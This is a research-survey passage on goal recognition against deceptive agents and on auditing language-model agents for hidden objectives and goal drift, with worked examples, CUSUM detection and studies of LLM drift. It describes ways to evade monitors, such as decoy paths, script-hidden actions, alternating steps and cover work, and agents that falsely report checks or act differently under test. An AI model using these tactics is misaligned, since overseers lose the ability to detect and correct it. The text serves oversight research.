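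There were five kinds of behaviour. Two were optimal plans, one for a safe goal and one for a dangerous goal. In the other three, the agent had a dangerous goal but did not go straight to it. Deceptive plans, which came from the shoe-tying algorithm, made another destination look at least as probable as the real one. Obfuscating plans kept a dangerous and a safe goal about equally probable. Loitering agents went directly to the edge of the dangerous goal's radius, then moved randomly before finishing.

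| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Steps before flagging | Distance to nearest dangerous goal when flagged | Actions between "Suspicious" and "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, safe | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Optimal, dangerous | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Deception | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

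Deception and obfuscation often delayed suspicion. Participants let agents that used either behaviour get about three steps closer to a dangerous goal than agents that went there directly. The distances varied widely between trials, but the difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the results for the two behaviours. Most participants still stopped the agent eventually.

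Loitering agents stayed under suspicion longest, with about eight actions between the two button presses. The study's design probably contributed, because they spent a fixed period near the goal without finishing, which gave people more time to hesitate.

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours looked significantly more suspicious than the baselines. However, the share of participants who flagged each behaviour supports this conclusion only for the safe baseline. Participants flagged the direct route to a dangerous goal slightly more often than any other behaviour.

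The researchers also expected obfuscation to be harder in the warehouse, where a robot can push a box into a corner but can't pull it out. One irreversible push may rule out several goals and reveal the robot's intention early. But they found no significant difference between the three settings for obfuscation.

The experiment shows that definitions taken from goal recognition can produce behaviour that misleads people for a while. It did not test an automatic recogniser, so it can't show that software would respond the same way. A recogniser using the formula behind the deceptive plans would, by definition, favour the wrong goal or be undecided at the deceptive steps. People could use other clues, such as an odd change of direction. They also had an easier task, because they only had to tell dangerous goals from safe ones without naming the goal.

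The participants knew that some agents might be dangerous, and four of the five behaviours led to a dangerous goal. People expecting mostly harmless agents might press "Stop" less readily. If they still pressed it at the rates in the table, and 1 agent in 100 were dangerous, only about one stop in 17 would be justified.

### Lower confidence and greater suspicion

One defence is to lower the recogniser's confidence when no goal explains the behaviour well. The self-modulating formula does this by reducing β when an agent wastes effort. Against the passenger who visits the left gate first, it lowers confidence at the wrong time. The walk to the left gate is an optimal plan for reaching it, so the formula keeps β at 1 and assigns the false goal a probability of 0.9997. The path looks wasteful only once the passenger turns back, so the formula becomes less confident as the true goal becomes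 clear. One step from the right gate, it gives that gate a probability of 0.86 (with γ = 2), compared with 0.998 when β is fixed.

Lowering confidence doesn't help against the passenger who walks straight up either, because that path has no wasted steps and the recogniser already assigns the gates equal probability. In this case, the observer needs a policy for acting under uncertainty.

Another defence is to model the agent's model of the observer and work out how an agent with each goal would act to conceal that goal. Suppose 1 passenger in 100 wants the right gate and always conceals this by walking straight up first. The other 99 are equally likely to want either gate and choose at random among the 210 shortest routes to it. Only one of those routes begins with six steps up. An observer who sees a passenger take these six steps should assign a 68 per cent probability to concealment and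 an 84 per cent probability to the right gate, whereas the naive formula still gives 50 per cent for the right gate.

This gain depends on knowing how honest passengers walk. If a tenth of them habitually go straight up before turning, the probability that the passenger is hiding something falls to 9 per cent. An observer who didn't know about the habit would wrongly suspect many honest people.

The observer also has to know what kind of deception to expect. As Masters, Gallagher and colleagues note, almost any behaviour may later turn out to have been adversarial, and successful deception may never come to light. Expecting to be deceived isn't enough, because, as Masters, Smith and Kirley point out, stage magicians reliably fool audiences who expect to be fooled.

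### Testing the agent

An observer can also act to gather information. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Shvo and McIlraith (2020) let the observer plan these actions, such as flying a drone to a location and checking who is there. In their example, the police want to know whether a fugitive is heading for the airport, the train station or the bus station. Every route to the airport passes the library, so "fugitive at the library" is a landmark for the airport. The library is a useful place to send the drone because it isn't a landmark for the other two goals.

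The method chooses landmarks that few goals share and uses a planner to work out how to check one of them. In tests on seven domains with 15 problems each, the active observer settled on the true goal earlier than a passive one. In the domain with the smallest gain, the passive observer settled with 84.8 per cent of the agent's actions still to come, and the active one with 90.3 per cent. In the domain with the largest gain, the figures were 44.1 and 65.9 per cent. Planning a check took only a few seconds, but the tests didn't include the time needed to carry it out, which could make the result come too late to be useful.

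All the agents in these tests followed optimal plans and made no attempt to deceive. A deceptive agent could exploit the way the method eliminates goals. Shvo and McIlraith distinguish two kinds of elimination. An observation refutes a goal if no plan for that goal is compatible with it, but only "weakly eliminates" a goal if the observed fact is a landmark for another goal and not for this one. A fugitive heading for the bus station could deliberately walk past the library, leading the police to wrongly eliminate the bus station. This trick would not work if the police eliminated only refuted goals, but they could rarely refute a goal while the fugitive could still turn round.

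The observer can also put up a barrier during the task to provoke a revealing response. If a guard closes the way ahead when the passenger reaches (0, 3), turning left adds two steps to the route to the right gate, so the passenger can no longer hide that goal without walking farther. But a passenger willing to walk the extra steps can still turn left and mislead the observer.

Interference can also cause problems. Shvo and McIlraith usually prevent the observer from taking any action that affects a landmark. When they removed this restriction, the planner produced plans that made some goals impossible, for instance by changing locks or shutting down servers. This ends the uncertainty without revealing the agent's original goal, and it harms agents with legitimate goals. The agent may also notice the test and change its behaviour. Shvo and McIlraith suggest that observers may sometimes need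 to hide their actions.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* describes an earlier formulation, by Amato and Baisero in 2019, in which the observer must balance gathering information against a task of its own.

### Blocking a goal before it is certain

If waiting for certainty would take too long, the observer can try to block the goal before identifying it. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that prevents an opponent from reaching its goal by removing a landmark the opponent still needs. If all the goals that remain likely share a landmark, the agent can remove it without knowing which goal is the true one. In the kitchen, turning off the heat before the water boils stops both pasta and eggs.

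Often the preventer cannot reach any shared landmark in time. In that case, an earlier version of the method waited for more observations. The new version moves while it waits, towards a central position that keeps the average distance to the possible landmarks low. The table shows how often each approach stopped the opponent in 100 random tasks per domain, with random movement for comparison.

| Domain | Waits | Moves at random | Moves to a central position |
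|---|---|---|---|
| Police chase | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Stacking blocks while an opponent paints them | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Mars rover against a saboteur | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Competing for job candidates | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Moving early helped in all four domains, although it sometimes takes the preventer away from where it turns out to be needed. The results assume that the opponent's goal is on the list, that the opponent follows an optimal plan and never changes its mind, and that it can't restore a landmark that the preventer has removed. Pozanco and colleagues leave deceptive opponents to future work.

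The method should cope better with an opponent that hides its goal than with one that pretends to pursue another. When the goal is hidden, it looks as likely as some others and stays on the list of likely goals, so the preventer looks for a landmark they share. If the opponent convincingly approaches a false goal, the true one drops off that list, and the preventer may then block the wrong place.

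An observer could avoid being misled by protecting the dangerous goal itself, regardless of how likely the goal is ranked. A guard posted at the right-hand gate can't be drawn away by a passenger who walks left. But the guard has to stay there permanently, and if the gate is closed, every honest passenger who needs it has to go elsewhere. Similarly, turning off the heat in the kitchen stops someone from making a dangerous dish, but it also stops everyone else from cooking dinner.

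### When the agent knows the recogniser

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two gates and must choose before the passenger is close. A naive guard goes to the gate the passenger seems to be approaching, so a passenger who wants the right-hand gate unguarded should walk left first. A guard who expects this trick goes to the other gate, so the passenger should walk right from the start. If the guard expects that too, the guard should again go to the gate the passenger seems to be approaching. Each side can always do better by thinking one step further than the other, so the reasoning has no natural stopping point.

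*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (2025) notes that most earlier work stops this regress by assuming a naive observer whose reasoning the deceiver knows. Game theorists instead look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. If passengers lose nothing by misleading the guard, those with different goals can make their approaches identical, and the guard learns nothing by watching. Masters and Sardina cite a similar conclusion by Hespanha, that an observer who doesn't know what to believe must decide as if they had observed nothing.

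Behaviour becomes informative again when misleading the observer takes a lot of time or energy. A passenger with only four steps to spare can't visit the left gate and still reach the right gate in time. *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* makes this point about physical agents, whose energy and movement limit how much they can deceive, and contrasts them with attackers in cybersecurity, who can send false signals with few resources.

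A passenger who knows how the recogniser works still can't mislead it inside the radius of maximum probability, because that bound holds for every path. But it holds only while the recogniser keeps using Δ₂ and equal priors. If the guard starts to treat an approach to the passenger's real gate as a bluff, the guarantee no longer applies, and the guard may be wrong even when the passenger is one step from the gate.

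When an actor and an observer meet repeatedly, both can learn. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that classical recognisers usually treat each episode separately and don't adapt to an opponent they have met before. Its experiments instead use a neural network that can learn as the observer. Such an observer may come to recognise a particular trick, but a passenger who knows this can stop using it, or can walk honestly to the left gate for weeks so that the observer learns to expect the left gate whenever the passenger heads that way. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that act differently when tested, because the observer learns from their behaviour during the test.

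## How an audit of a running AI agent would work

An operator could run a goal recogniser on an AI agent's actions and ask a person to step in when a goal other than the assigned one starts to look likely. No published system appears to do this for language-model agents using a domain model and a list of candidate goals. The audit described here therefore combines existing methods, and its worked numbers come from an invented example.

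### Systems that come close

The nearest published system is Microsoft's, described in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026). It gives each agent an "intent profile" that lists its purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must not do. A language model then compares the record of a finished run with the profile. On more than 10,000 runs in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, this detector had an AUROC of 0.949, which means that a randomly chosen bad run had a 94.9% chance of getting a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Without any information about the agent's purpose, the AUROC was 0.843. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's current request, reached 0.909.

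Knowing the purpose helps, but the detector sorts runs into classes such as "out of scope" and "malicious" and doesn't identify the goal the agent was pursuing instead.

Other systems check each action as it happens. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) asks a language model whether an action obviously serves the user's goal, and analyses the action further if the answer is no. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that sends every tool call through a classifier, which Anthropic says is meant to catch dangerous actions that don't match what the user intended. The mode is now the default on four of Anthropic's subscription plans, according to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. All of these systems compare behaviour with one goal or purpose, while a goal recogniser would also compare it with specific alternatives.

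### Recording what the agent does

Suppose an operator asks an agent to set up a company's file server, where ten settings matter and each tool call changes one of them at a cost of 1. The assigned goal, A, requires changing six settings and leaving the other four as they are. The operator fears that the agent might instead pursue goal H, which is to open the server to an outsider. H requires changing three of A's six settings and all four that A leaves alone. It also requires leaving A's other three settings unchanged, so the access log, for example, must be turned on for A but stay off for H. At the start, A is six steps away and H is seven.

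The audit begins with a log of every tool call, including its arguments, its result and whether it succeeded. The tools have to produce this log, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes agents that plan to verify something, skip the check and then claim to have done it. An evaluator can catch this by looking for the tool call that the claim implies.

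A recogniser can give a wrong result even when the log is accurate. If the server rejects the agent's attempt to admit an outside account, no setting changes, so both goals are as far away as before. A recogniser that uses only the current state does not take the attempt into account, although any human reviewer would want to know about it. The log can also be incomplete, for instance if the agent hands part of the work to a second agent whose calls nobody records.

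### Translating tool calls into symbolic actions

Next, the auditor has to translate each tool call into an action with preconditions and effects. This requires the call's arguments as well as the tool's name, because the same tool may send a report to the manager or to a stranger.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, studied whether language models can write such descriptions, which they call contracts. A contract lists the facts a tool requires (its preconditions), the facts it produces (its effects), a risk level and optionally a cost. They wanted to show an agent only the tools it needs at each step, but a recogniser could use the same information. For 100 invented tools, the models inferred preconditions from documentation almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 1.00, but did less well on effects, at 0.77. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list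 of events, when the next tool needed the identifier of one event.

Adding recordings of the tools in use to the documentation improved the contracts. With both, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an F1 of 0.98 on effects, and 77 per cent of its contracts matched the reference exactly. In a separate test of 283 steps, its contracts led to the correct next tool 84 per cent of the time when based on documentation alone and every time when based on both.

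These results are encouraging for ordinary work, but an auditor also needs to know what a tool can do when misused. The recordings came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, and Babu and Iyer warn that a tool may have effects that never appear in the available recordings. If nobody has used the backup tool to copy files to an outside server, a contract learned from recordings may omit that effect. If it does, the recogniser will overestimate the distance to H.

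### When one call hides many actions

The most serious translation problem is that many agents can write and run scripts. The log contains a single call, "run script", but the script might change all ten settings. If the domain model gives that call no effects, the recogniser will miss everything the script does. If the auditor compares the settings before and after the call, the recogniser will get the right state, but by then the agent may already have achieved H.

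Adding scripts to the domain model as a general-purpose action doesn't help either. If one script can produce any combination of settings, every goal is one action away from the initial state, so nothing the agent does before running the script brings it closer to one goal than to another.

A better remedy is to have the operating system record each file the script opens and each connection it makes, so that the auditor can translate those events instead of the tool call. The resulting log is much longer, and many of its events are unrelated to any goal. The auditor can also run the script on a copy of the server first and inspect the result, although the script may behave differently there. Reading the code before it runs is useful for short scripts, but no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

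### Listing the goals

The list starts with the assigned goal, but user requests are often vague. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) gives the example of "handle my dentist appointment", which could mean finding, rescheduling or cancelling it. Their system writes the possible meanings as symbolic goals, using the same facts as the tool contracts, and gives each a confidence score. If the best score is too low, or too close to the second best, the agent has to ask the user.

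In tests with seven language models on 120 tasks, agents carried out the wrong goal 19.4 per cent of the time when the system always accepted the most likely meaning of a request. When the system could ask for clarification, this fell to 2.5 per cent. The system infers goals from the request rather than from the agent's actions, so it isn't an audit. But an auditor needs something like it to distinguish an agent that honestly misreads a request from one with a hidden objective.

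The auditor then adds the alternative goals they fear the agent may be pursuing. Masters and colleagues call such goals "risky" and define them as a subset of the known goals. This leaves out any dangerous goal that nobody has thought of, and the recogniser may misidentify such a goal as H or even A.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how fully the auditor describes A. Suppose the auditor lists only the six changes and leaves out the requirement that the other four settings stay as they are. Each step that opens the server to an outsider then no longer takes the agent further from A, so it provides half as much evidence.

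An agent can usually complete a task faithfully in several ways, such as by using different tools or doing independent steps in a different order. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) therefore measures drift against a set of acceptable runs. A recogniser with a domain model doesn't need such a set.

### Updating the probabilities

After each action, the recogniser can apply the simplified distance formula. With s as the start, n as the current state and P(G) as the prior, the posterior of each goal is proportional to

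P(G) · exp(−β [c(n, G) − c(s, G)]).

Suppose β is 1 and the prior of H is 0.001. The agent first makes the three changes that both goals require. Both goals are now three steps closer, with A three steps away and H four, so the posterior of H is still 0.1 per cent. The agent then makes the four changes that only H requires. Each change brings H one step closer and takes A one step further away, because the agent would have to reverse it to complete the assigned task. Each change therefore multiplies the odds of H against A by exp(2), or about 7.4.

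After the second of these changes, for example, H is two steps away and A is five. The bracket is 2 − 7 = −5 for H and 5 − 6 = −1 for A, so the agent's progress favours H by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. Multiplying by the prior odds of 0.001 to 0.999 gives odds of 0.055, or a probability of 5 per cent.

The table gives the posterior of H for different priors and values of β.

| Changes only H requires | Prior 0.001, β = 1 | Prior 0.01, β = 1 | Prior 0.0001, β = 1 | Prior 0.001, β = 0.5 | Prior 0.001, β = 2 |
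|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 7% | 0.07% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 80% | 4% | 2% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 75% | 97% | 23% | 5% | 99.99% |

With the original values, the probability of H passes one half only at the fourth change, when the agent has already achieved H. A prior ten times higher brings this forward by one step. β matters even more. With β = 0.5, the probability is still only 5 per cent when the server is open to the outsider, while with β = 2 it reaches 75 per cent two steps earlier. An operator could estimate β from past runs with known goals, but an agent that wastes many calls on honest work would have a low β, so the audit would react slowly.

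Masters and colleagues use the formula with β = 1 and no prior term, which amounts to equal priors. These settings would put H at 88 per cent after a single change. That is far too sensitive for an audit, because any honest mistake that happened to favour H would look like near-proof of it.

A long list of feared goals makes each of them harder to detect. If the auditor divides the prior of 0.001 equally among 50 goals, the probability of H starts at 0.00002 and reaches only about 6 per cent when the agent achieves H. But several feared goals may share the same steps, so the auditor should add up their probabilities before deciding whether to act.

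An agent may also pursue both goals. Suppose A doesn't mention the four settings and H doesn't mention A's other three, so the two goals no longer conflict. If the agent opens the server and then finishes the assigned task, H has a posterior of 0.3 per cent, because the last three steps would be wasted effort for an agent that wanted only H. The auditor therefore needs "A and H" as a separate candidate. If that candidate replaces H and has a prior of 0.001, its posterior is 5 per cent.

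### Setting the threshold for human review

A threshold of one half is too high in this example. If an early review prevents harm worth 100 times the cost of the review, reviewing makes sense whenever the probability of H exceeds 1 per cent. At that threshold, the alarm comes after the second of the four changes. The agent has to pause during the review because it could make the other two changes in seconds.

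The operator also has to decide what an alarm should do. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) tested two responses on simulated household agents. Prompting the agent again when their monitor predicted danger reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agents completed 80 per cent as many tasks as without the monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

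A low threshold produces many false alarms when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose an operator audits 100,000 runs and 100 of them have a hidden objective, in line with the prior of 0.001. The audit detects 90 per cent of those 100 runs and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 100 | 90 |
| No hidden objective | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

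Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, or about one in 23. An alarm raises the odds that a run has a hidden objective by a factor of 45, which is slightly weaker evidence than two of the changes in the server example. If each review takes 15 minutes, the operator needs 522 hours to find the 90 cases, and the audit misses 10 others. The operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.09 per cent for half of the alarms to be real.

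A false-alarm rate that is low per action can also be high per run. The blog gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's figures for the classifier in Claude Code. The full system wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If false alarms were independent, about 18 per cent of honest runs of 50 calls would have at least one. They probably cluster in unusual runs, so the true share would be lower. An operator should therefore measure false alarms per run, using runs that people have checked.

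### Hidden from the start or adopted later

The posterior of H combines two possibilities. The agent may have pursued H from the start (a hidden objective), or it may have started on A and switched to H (goal drift). The remedies differ because a hidden objective suggests a problem with the model or its instructions, while drift suggests that something during the task caused the switch.

Standard goal recognition doesn't address this question. Masters and Vered list a fixed goal among the field's default assumptions and note that, by 2021, few researchers had followed up on Baker and colleagues' 2005 work on changing goals. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called change-point detection, for much longer. The aim is to find when a stream of data starts to behave differently.

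To apply it here, the auditor compares three hypotheses: A throughout, H throughout, and A until step t followed by H. Let the evidence from step i be

xᵢ = β · (progress towards H − progress towards A),

where progress is the fall in the remaining cost. Adding up all the xᵢ gives the logarithm of the factor by which the run favours H throughout over A throughout. For a switch after step t, the auditor adds up only the evidence from later steps, because both hypotheses have the agent pursuing A until then. (A full calculation would also take into account the other actions open to the agent at each step.)

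In the server example, the evidence from the seven steps is 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The total is 8 whether the agent pursued H throughout or switched after step 3. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent had a hidden objective or drifted, because everything it did for A was also required for H, so only the priors can favour one explanation.

Now suppose the agent first makes two of the changes that only A requires. It then reverses them and makes the four changes for H. A standard method called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total of the evidence but never lets it fall below zero:

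Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)

This total equals the evidence for the best-fitting moment to switch.

| Step | Remaining cost of A | Remaining cost of H | Total for H throughout | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 11 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

A prior of 0.001 requires a total of about 7 to reach even odds. CUSUM passes 7 at step 9, when the agent is still two steps from H. The total for H throughout passes 7 only at step 11, because the early work on A counts against H. By the end, the run is about 55 times more likely under a switch to H after step 5 than under H throughout.

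Allowing for a switch at any moment also creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If the auditor spreads the prior of 0.001 over ten possible moments, the threshold rises to about 9.2, and CUSUM passes it at step 10. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as controlling false alarms while minimising the delay in detecting a change. It adds that the monitor's old calibration may no longer hold after an alarm.

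The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per step, which here is 7/2, or four steps in practice. *Trivium* (2026) gives a similar relationship and notes that the guarantee covers only detectable changes. An agent that alternates between one step for H and one for A would never push the CUSUM total above 2. Such mixtures may be uncommon. One test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) changed agents' instructions partway through, and the agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one rather than a mixture.

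*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to running agents, but to detect signs of failure rather than to compare goals. It cites earlier work in which methods for explaining failures identified the responsible step only 14 per cent of the time. Finding the moment of a goal switch could be similarly hard in a log that is messier than a record of ten server settings.

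A clear switch can have more than one explanation. The user may have changed the request, in which case the auditor has to replace A from that point on. Or the agent may have had H from the start and made two changes for A as cover, which would leave exactly the same log as an agent that drifted.

### The case for and against

The main attraction of this method is that a reviewer can check why it raised an alarm. For example, the recogniser can report that the agent has made two changes that H requires but that the agent would have to reverse to achieve A. If the reviewer knows that the user asked for one of those changes, they can correct A and recompute the result. A language model's verdict is harder to check. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* found that language models were often overconfident when they had seen few actions, and that the order in which the goals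 were listed could affect their answers.

The audit also doesn't rely on the agent's description of its own goal. It needs no access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a model from another company could still run the audit.

One objection is that many tasks have no clear final state. A file server has settings to get right, but "improve our website" could end in countless ways. An agent might also spend most of its time reading and searching, which are consistent with almost any goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything and can design new environments for the agent, and the agent is an optimal planner that generalises perfectly to those environments. An operator watching an agent do ordinary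 work can't assume that any of these conditions hold.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether observers can distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. The distance formula is open to this criticism. An agent that obtains an administrator's password to fix one setting also gets closer to many harmful goals, whether or not it wants any of them. If a more limited password would have been enough, the recogniser can't distinguish carelessness from preparation for something else.

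Modelling also takes a lot of work. Babu and Iyer consider writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools laborious and error-prone, and say the contracts are hard to keep up to date. An audit needs those contracts as well as a list of feared goals, costs, priors and a value for β. The effort is easier to justify for an agent that does the same kind of work thousands of times than for a general assistant.

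### Forbidding actions instead

An operator could avoid much of this work by forbidding certain actions. *MENTOR* (2026) places a monitor between an agent and its tools to check each call against formal rules derived from a manual. The monitor lets safe calls through and blocks the rest, telling the agent how to repair the arguments or which call has to come first. Claude Code's classifier also follows rules. According to gu-log, it has more than 20 by default, covering actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review, with exceptions for routine work.

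In the server example, forbidding a change works better than goal recognition. H requires all four of the changes that A rules out, so each is a landmark for H, and blocking any one of them makes H impossible. The rule requires no prior or β, works no matter how badly the agent plans, and never interferes with A. If the server enforces the rule, it also applies to changes made by a script.

The rule becomes a problem when a later user has a good reason to give an outsider access. The operator can add an exception, but somebody has to decide whether a run qualifies, which again depends on its purpose. Events also have to be translated into symbols before a rule can be applied to them. *MENTOR* uses a language model for part of this translation, because tasks and some tool outputs are in ordinary language.

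*ProbGuard* takes an approach between rules and goal recognition. It learns from past runs how an agent tends to move between symbolic states, and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a household agent turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. Both actions are harmless by themselves, but the risk grows the longer the agent stays away. Because the agent has no bad goal, goal recognition would give no reason to raise an alarm.

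An agent can pursue some harmful goals using only permitted actions. Copty and colleagues note that an authorised tool call can still serve a purpose the agent was never meant to have. For example, an agent that prepares sales reports has to read customer records and save files, so the operator can't forbid either action. But the agent could use both to build a private copy of the customer database. A goal recogniser is most useful in cases like this, if the legitimate and harmful tasks start to differ early enough for a reviewer to step in. If they differ only in the last call, for example in where the agent sends the file, the operator would do better to require approval for that call.

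## What is known about goals in present AI agents

The file-server audit was based on the assumptions that the agent had a definite goal, worked towards it fairly efficiently and left an accurate log. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how far these assumptions hold for language-model agents, although none used a goal recogniser.

### Drift away from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each three-month step, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell stocks. Each goal suited a different group of stocks, so the agent could not serve both with the same money.

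The researchers then pressured the agent with news articles about the fund's struggles or its competitors' success, and with emails from clients and employees complaining about the fund's direction. None of these messages directly told the agent to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run to a baseline run without pressure. If the agent invests 80 per cent of its available budget in the right stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

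In a second experiment, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached a target, and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. It had to notice for itself when the fund had reached the target. Here the researchers also measured drift through inaction, which is the extra share of the final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal.

| Model | Pressure against a profit goal, plain prompt | After a period on a temporary goal |
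|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | none through actions, minimal through inaction |
| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | substantial after long periods |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | mostly through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | substantial after 16 steps |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst in the first test and clearly the best in the second, largely because the prompts differed. The scores in the middle column come from a prompt that only stated the goal. When the prompt also told the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely, drift under pressure almost disappeared. The second test always used this stronger kind of prompt.

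The plain prompt may therefore have left unclear how much other considerations mattered. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Some of the measured drift may be a compromise between the assigned goal and values from training. A recogniser that lists only "maximise profits" and "minimise emissions" could misclassify such a compromise as a change of goal.

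Drift through inaction was usually larger than drift through actions, and it is harder for a recogniser to detect. Suppose the agent should sell ten holdings when it returns to its main goal but sells none. The remaining cost of each goal stays the same, so the change-point test from the file-server audit gives no evidence of a switch. To detect this drift, the auditor would need to specify how soon the agent should sell the holdings.

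Drift increased with the length of the temporary period, perhaps because the original instructions were further back in the agent's input. But when that period was replaced with an equally long meaningless message, the drift scores were mostly much lower. When the incoming messages were kept and the agent's own responses were replaced with random text, drift rose with the number of these responses. This suggests that agents tend to imitate the earlier behaviour in their own records, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

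An agent that imitates its past actions is following a routine, so those actions may be a poor guide to what it will do when circumstances change.

### Drift that one agent passes to another

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. During 30 steps of pressure, all the newer models showed little or no drift. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted substantially.

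The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, giving it the same profit goal and the record of everything GPT-4o mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

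A harder test used a record in which GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal and another 10 after it should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within 10 further steps. Most of the others used new money to buy profitable stocks, as assigned, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, so their portfolios still partly reflected the old goal.

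Unclear instructions again explained part of the problem. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all with this prompt.

The researchers also tested which instruction models followed when the system prompt and the user gave them opposite goals. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it was prone to inheriting drift. Some models that resisted drift better usually obeyed the user, so an operator can't rely on a simple obedience test to predict drift. A smaller experiment in a simulated emergency department suggested that the effect of an inherited record also depends heavily on the task.

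These results matter for an audit because agents often continue work that another agent started. The auditor should record each handover, because otherwise the new agent's first actions may look like a sudden change of goal when it is only continuing the previous agent's work. The auditor could also assign a higher prior probability to goal drift after a handover.

### Whether agents use the abilities they have

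Even an agent that keeps its assigned goal may not try very hard to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

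Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and full use of the agent's abilities would give 17. If the agent's towers average 16.2 centimetres, they are 1.2 centimetres taller than random choices would give, out of a possible 2, so its score is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

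The researchers tested each model's abilities separately to estimate what it could do. In one test, the model had to estimate the height of a single block. The measurements were noisy, but the model could repeat them to get a better estimate. The researchers then simulated how well the model would build towers if it measured blocks as carefully during that larger task as it had in the test.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but they still appeared to fall somewhat short on tasks that required measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not eliminate the shortfall.

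This weakens the rationality assumption in an unusual way, because cost-based recognisers allow for agents that take too many steps, and these agents took too few. If each measurement has a cost of 1 and the domain model treats a single measurement as enough, careless work looks optimal. If the domain model instead requires five measurements per block, the agent never completes a plan for the tallest tower and appears to have a different goal. It may in fact have one, since Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly.

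The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, which suggests that effort is partly a stable trait. An auditor could therefore measure how thoroughly an agent usually works and take this into account. But the experiment measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a low score can't be used to tell whether an agent was pursuing another goal or none.

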